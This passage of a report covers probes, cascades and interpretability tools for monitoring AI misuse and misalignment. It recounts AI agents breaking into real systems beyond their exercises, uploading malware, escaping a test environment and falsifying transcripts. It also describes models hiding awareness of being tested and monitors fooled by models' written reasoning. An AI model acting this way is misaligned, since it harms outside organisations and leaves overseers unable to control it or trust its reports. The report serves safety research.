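The second stage may dismiss fewer than 99% of false alarms, because the harmless exchanges that reach it are the ones that resemble attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of short, harmless questions about security. If it also flagged 14.1% of the monitor's false alarms, about 1,400 of them would remain alongside the 81 real alarms.

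Kramár and colleagues tested a slightly different arrangement called a *cascade*, which has two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash also gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone.

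Adding the probe, a weaker classifier, improves on Flash alone because the two make different mistakes. The selected probe missed 3% of the long attacks and Flash missed 6%, but Flash did better on conversations with several turns. The margins of error overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

Google used these findings when it added probes for cyber misuse to user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes are wrong. The probes in the study read only the user's prompts, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether the probes could detect harm partway through a reply. The researchers also say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

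Anthropic has deployed a similar cascade, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's research system, which uses linear probes that read every layer. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. This is strong evidence that no single attack works on everything, but an attack that succeeded on seven of the questions would not have counted.

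### How accurate is ICP?

Users often have agents work for hours, so it helps to know which part of a session is harmful. Alfano and colleagues therefore used a language model to divide 52,387 training conversations into *chunks*, each containing one request, action or explanation, and to label each chunk as harmful or harmless. They left chunks unlabelled if the model couldn't classify them consistently, and ended up with about a million labelled chunks.

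ICP was compared with several language models, including Kimi K3, that read the text. One setting allowed alarms on 1% of harmless validation conversations, and the other allowed them on 5%.

| Test result | ICP, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting | ICP, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful chunks detected | 65.0% | 27.7% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 80.2% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
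| Harmless conversations flagged | 0.98% | 1.22% | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.09% | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Isolated harmful requests detected | 67.6% | 57.6% | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless security requests flagged | 2.00% | 0.13% | 5.73% | 2.93% |

At the 5% setting, ICP detected 20 percentage points more harmful chunks than Kimi K3 but only 1.5 points more harmful conversations, so its main advantage there was in locating the harm. The comparison also favours ICP because it learned from labels made by the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk.

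ICP kept only some of its strengths on isolated requests, which differ from the long agent sessions it was trained on. At the 1% setting, it detected more harmful requests than Kimi K3 but also flagged about 15 times as many harmless ones. All three language models separated harmful from harmless requests slightly better than ICP across thresholds that kept false alarms below 10%.

Testing only on simulated attacks would also have overstated how well ICP works in real use. At the 1% setting, it detected 92.1% of harmful conversations from the researchers' own simulated attacks, but 72.7% of those in data from deployment.

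The false alarm rate on ordinary coding sessions is the closest match to the earlier example. At ICP's stricter setting it was 0.09%, which would mean about 9,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions. The looser setting would give about 56,000. Confirming a much lower rate than 0.09% takes a very large test. One of the language models flagged none of the 3,217 sessions at either setting, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends to 0.12%, or 12,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

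At the 5% setting, ICP's first alarm came before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% of harmful conversations and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alarm. The 94.1% detection rate includes the late alarms, so an operator who wants to prevent harm, rather than just record it, can't rely on that figure.

A probe trained on labels for each chunk of a conversation was much better at locating harmful requests than a matching probe trained on one label per conversation. It scored 0.90, compared with 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.96 against 0.95. An operator who only wants to choose conversations for later review may not need the more expensive chunk labels.

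The researchers also replayed attack attempts recorded before Beam had ICP, 8.27% of which had succeeded. At the 5% setting, ICP would have flagged most of the successful attempts by the end of the reply, leaving 0.56% of all attempts successful and unflagged. For 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, at least one successful attempt remained unflagged. Since the attacking system had never received feedback from ICP, the replay doesn't show how well the monitor would do against attackers who knew about it.

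### What an alarm means

A monitor detects something in the current exchange, such as a topic, a harmful request or a state of the model. The state may be unrelated to the user's intentions. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task properly.

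Misuse monitors seem to respond partly to the topic of security itself. At its 5% setting, ICP flagged 5.73% of isolated, harmless security requests but 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Google's selected probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions and 0.7% of short coding prompts. People doing harmless security work are therefore about ten times as likely to trigger a false alarm as people doing ordinary coding, even though both research groups trained their probes on examples of legitimate security work.

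These monitors don't measure how capable the model is. In the replayed attacks, most of ICP's detections came before Beam had begun its answer, so those alarms can't have depended on whether the answer would work. Two models asked for a computer worm could trigger the same alarm even if only one could write a worm that spreads. An alarm on the model's own commands shows that it is attempting something harmful, but someone would have to run those commands in a test environment to find out whether they work.

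A lack of alarms also doesn't show what a model can or can't do. If a monitor for cyber attacks raises no alarms for a year, users may not have requested an attack, or the monitor may have missed their requests. The model might still be able to carry out a serious attack, and its developer would need the elicitation methods described in the previous section to find out.

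## What does locating components add to monitoring?

The developers of ICP and of Google's probes chose their designs by how accurately they separated harmful exchanges from harmless ones, which didn't require finding out whether Beam or Gemini uses the information a probe reads. Finding that out takes extra work and adds little to some monitors. It matters more when inputs are unfamiliar or the model changes, and most when someone needs to know why a model misbehaved.

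### When a correlation is enough

A misuse monitor can rely on correlation, just as a smoke alarm works because smoke and fire nearly always occur together, even though smoke doesn't cause the fire. If a probe's score is high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, an operator can act on the score even if removing the probe's direction would leave the model's reply unchanged.

More elaborate methods haven't necessarily made better detectors. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs, which split activations into features. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that SAEs were good for finding explanations the team hadn't expected. He says they performed worse than linear probes and *steering vectors*, which are directions that researchers add to activations to change behaviour, when the team already knew which concept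 it wanted to detect or change.

A probe that relies on a correlation can fail when the correlation stops holding. If 95 of the 100 harmful requests in a test set mention hacking, a probe that detects only that topic would catch 95 of them. It would probably miss the request in the previous section, where the user called the destruction of a database "billing offboarding". But the model has to represent something about overwriting data to write the right command, so a probe for that information would still have something to detect.

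Testing whether the model uses a signal could help researchers choose between these two probes, but it doesn't guarantee the right choice. The model may have another route to the same output, as GPT-2 does with its backup name movers, and the test covers only the prompts that researchers tried. For misuse, researchers can also check a probe more directly by collecting disguised attacks and counting how many it misses. Google's researchers did this and found that their probe missed many rewritten attacks, without having to intervene on Gemini.

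That check requires labelled examples. People can usually tell whether a request asks for malware, but they can't directly observe whether a model suspects that it is being tested. If changing the signal changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, this partly makes up for the missing labels.

Causal evidence also helps an operator who wants to correct the model instead of stopping it, because an accurate probe doesn't guarantee an effective intervention. Basu and colleagues found this with patient messages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer behaviour.

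Even a monitor that relies on correlation has to read activations from the right place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences, to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in the *reward model*, the system that scored its answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate.

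The NLA's descriptions referred to reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for these biases. Two-thirds of the way through, they often mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. A monitor at the later layer would have detected individual biases but missed the motive behind them.

### When the model changes

Developers often train a model further after someone has built a probe to monitor it. In theory, a signal the model uses should survive this better than one it doesn't. If later layers read "this is unauthorised" along a particular direction, training that rotates the direction will damage the model's behaviour unless those layers change to match. Training can rotate an unused direction without causing this damage. But training can also change a used direction and the layers that read it together, so the model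 works as before while the probe reads the wrong direction.

Some earlier results bear indirectly on monitoring. The coding parameters that Kum and colleagues located still mattered after fine-tuning, so further training can leave much of a mechanism in place. But the directions Le and colleagues found in models told to do badly didn't carry over to models trained to underperform without a password, so a monitor built for one kind of underperformance could easily miss the other.

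Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, though they say they didn't study this carefully. None of this evidence compares signals a model uses with signals it doesn't. A direct test would start with two equally accurate probes, one on a direction whose removal changes the model's behaviour and one on a direction whose removal doesn't. Researchers would then fine-tune the model and see which probe lost more accuracy.

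### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Before releasing a model, developers test it in situations that might lead it to misbehave. Good behaviour in these tests means little if the model behaves well only because it recognises them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed 0% misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but was also much better than earlier models at recognising them.

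Anthropic's researchers responded with a very simple intervention:

test-awareness vector = activation on "you're in a test" − activation on "you are talking to a real user"

They subtracted this vector from Sonnet's activations and ran the tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Subtracting the vector changed the model's behaviour without anyone having to find the heads that recognise tests or trace a circuit. That change is good evidence that the model's earlier score depended partly on something in the vector. But a difference between two prompts can contain more than test awareness, and removing it might make a model less careful for other reasons. The 8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in ordinary use.

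Anthropic also tried to read Claude Opus 4.6's test awareness directly from its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used an NLA to describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation.

In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

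On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 was aware it might be in a test. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this in writing. The same method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the percentages are useful for comparing evaluations but don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

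To check the readings further, the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, although several of the differences could be noise. In six evaluations, they also added a test-awareness vector to the model's activations, which raised measured awareness every time, and then subtracted the vector, which lowered measured awareness.

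The steering result may only show that the NLA detected the vector, because the researchers put the vector into the same activations that the NLA then described. But in three other evaluations, subtracting the vector also made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often in its own writing.

In the rewritten prompts, the NLA may have picked up traces of test-like wording that didn't affect the model's behaviour. To show that awareness of being tested mattered, an experiment would have to change that behaviour, as the Sonnet experiment did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how steering changed the NLA's readings for Opus 4.6, but not whether it made the model misbehave more.

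### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

The same audit contains a clearer success. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the model began to use it. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA's references to Russian began before that word. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

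The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose native language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test.

An ordinary language detector would have caught every one of these replies, but it would not have helped find the faulty data.

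### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic later used its interpretability tools on a more serious problem. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

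In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the models had usually claimed in their written reasoning. In September, the company acknowledged in a longer assessment that it should not have relied on those claims alone. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

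Two readings of Mythos 5's activations suggest that it may have had doubts it didn't write down:

- An NLA indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to it as simulated, or 19%.
- The *template lens*, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word, picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps". It did so at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

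Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that what the model wrote differed from what it represented internally. That seems right, because the websites were real, and an NLA that partly reconstructs the context could describe them as real even if the model had never concluded that they were.

The NLA also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" when Mythos 5 denied doing any harm. Stable signs of this kind appeared in only 4% of those denials. Anthropic points out that the model was writing a justification at the time, so the NLA may just have described the text.

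Experiments on the transcripts revealed more about causes. The researchers returned to a point near a harmful action, changed the text in front of the model and let it continue:

| Model | Added text | What they measured | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | Says the target may be real | 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | Acts outside the exercise | About 45% | About 45% |
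| Mythos 5 | Reminder of permitted targets, just before it acts | Stops | 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of permitted targets, three turns earlier | Stops | 0% | 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company is years old | Acts against the company | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner saying that access is not permitted | Acts against the company | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | Acts against the company | 69% | 0% |

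Mythos 5 became far more likely to write that its target might be real, but it continued at about the same rate. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. For Opus 4.7, which had already written that its target was real, permission mattered much more than realism.

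These experiments show which changes in the text altered the models' behaviour, but not which components were responsible. Anthropic also didn't find a single root cause in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training, so training didn't seem to reward them directly.

### Would a monitor have caught them?

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. It applied the probes in its cyber classifiers to the models' actions alone, which did not require knowing why the models had misbehaved. The probes flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

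But the classifiers also flagged many earlier turns, when the models were still attacking the practice targets and hadn't reached the public internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much there. A monitor for the actual problem would have to distinguish an attack on a practice target from the same attack on a real company. Whether the model represents that difference depends on its internal state, and labelled examples are hard to get.

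A monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the same monitor flagged about 50%.

Investigators of another incident had no evidence from the models' internals to report. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), neither OpenAI's 51-page report nor the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluator, mentions activations or interpretability.

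METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. It also couldn't query the main model. Activations saved at the time would have been a useful check on the falsified passages, because rerunning the model on an altered transcript would only produce activations for the altered text. A simpler monitor might have been enough to catch the agents in the act. OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

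### What the laboratories want from interpretability

The Sonnet 4.5 case strongly influenced Nanda's thinking about how Google DeepMind's team should work. In December 2025, the team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. The team chooses problems it thinks matter for the safety of advanced AI, and measures progress on tasks with a clear result. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. By this standard, finding a circuit is worthwhile if it helps with something a probe can't do.

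Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how networks work, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's priorities include monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

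One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is the growing need to investigate incidents. The team also still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six orientations in the field, alongside an "ambitious" one that still aims for complete mechanistic understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, defends the search for understanding. It argues that interpretability takes more resources than other methods but has to compete with them on their own measures, so the work that survives may explain very little. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that Newton and Darwin could hardly have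 predicted how their theories would change the world. These arguments support funding long-term research, but they give no reason to expect better monitors soon.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's plan to detect structure in a model as it forms during training, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and train the model to reduce that estimate. Ordinary testing is poor at measuring rare failures. If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, a test of 100,000 has about a 99% chance of finding no failures. An estimate based on the model's mechanisms wouldn't require observing a failure. However, Winer calls the plan a "hoped-for pipeline", and it still needs several technical advances.

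OpenAI may also be interested in more complete accounts. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that most neurons are readable.

For now, most monitors in use are probes or language models that read text, while steering and NLAs help with audits and investigations. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so it is far too slow to check every token a popular model produces.

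An alarm tied to a whole circuit is still a proposal. It would go off when a set of components worked together as they do in, for example, deliberate deception, but not when a single direction became active because of the topic, which might reduce false alarms. But searches can find many accurate circuits for one task, so the alarm's developers would have to show that the model couldn't produce the same deception through components outside the monitored circuit.
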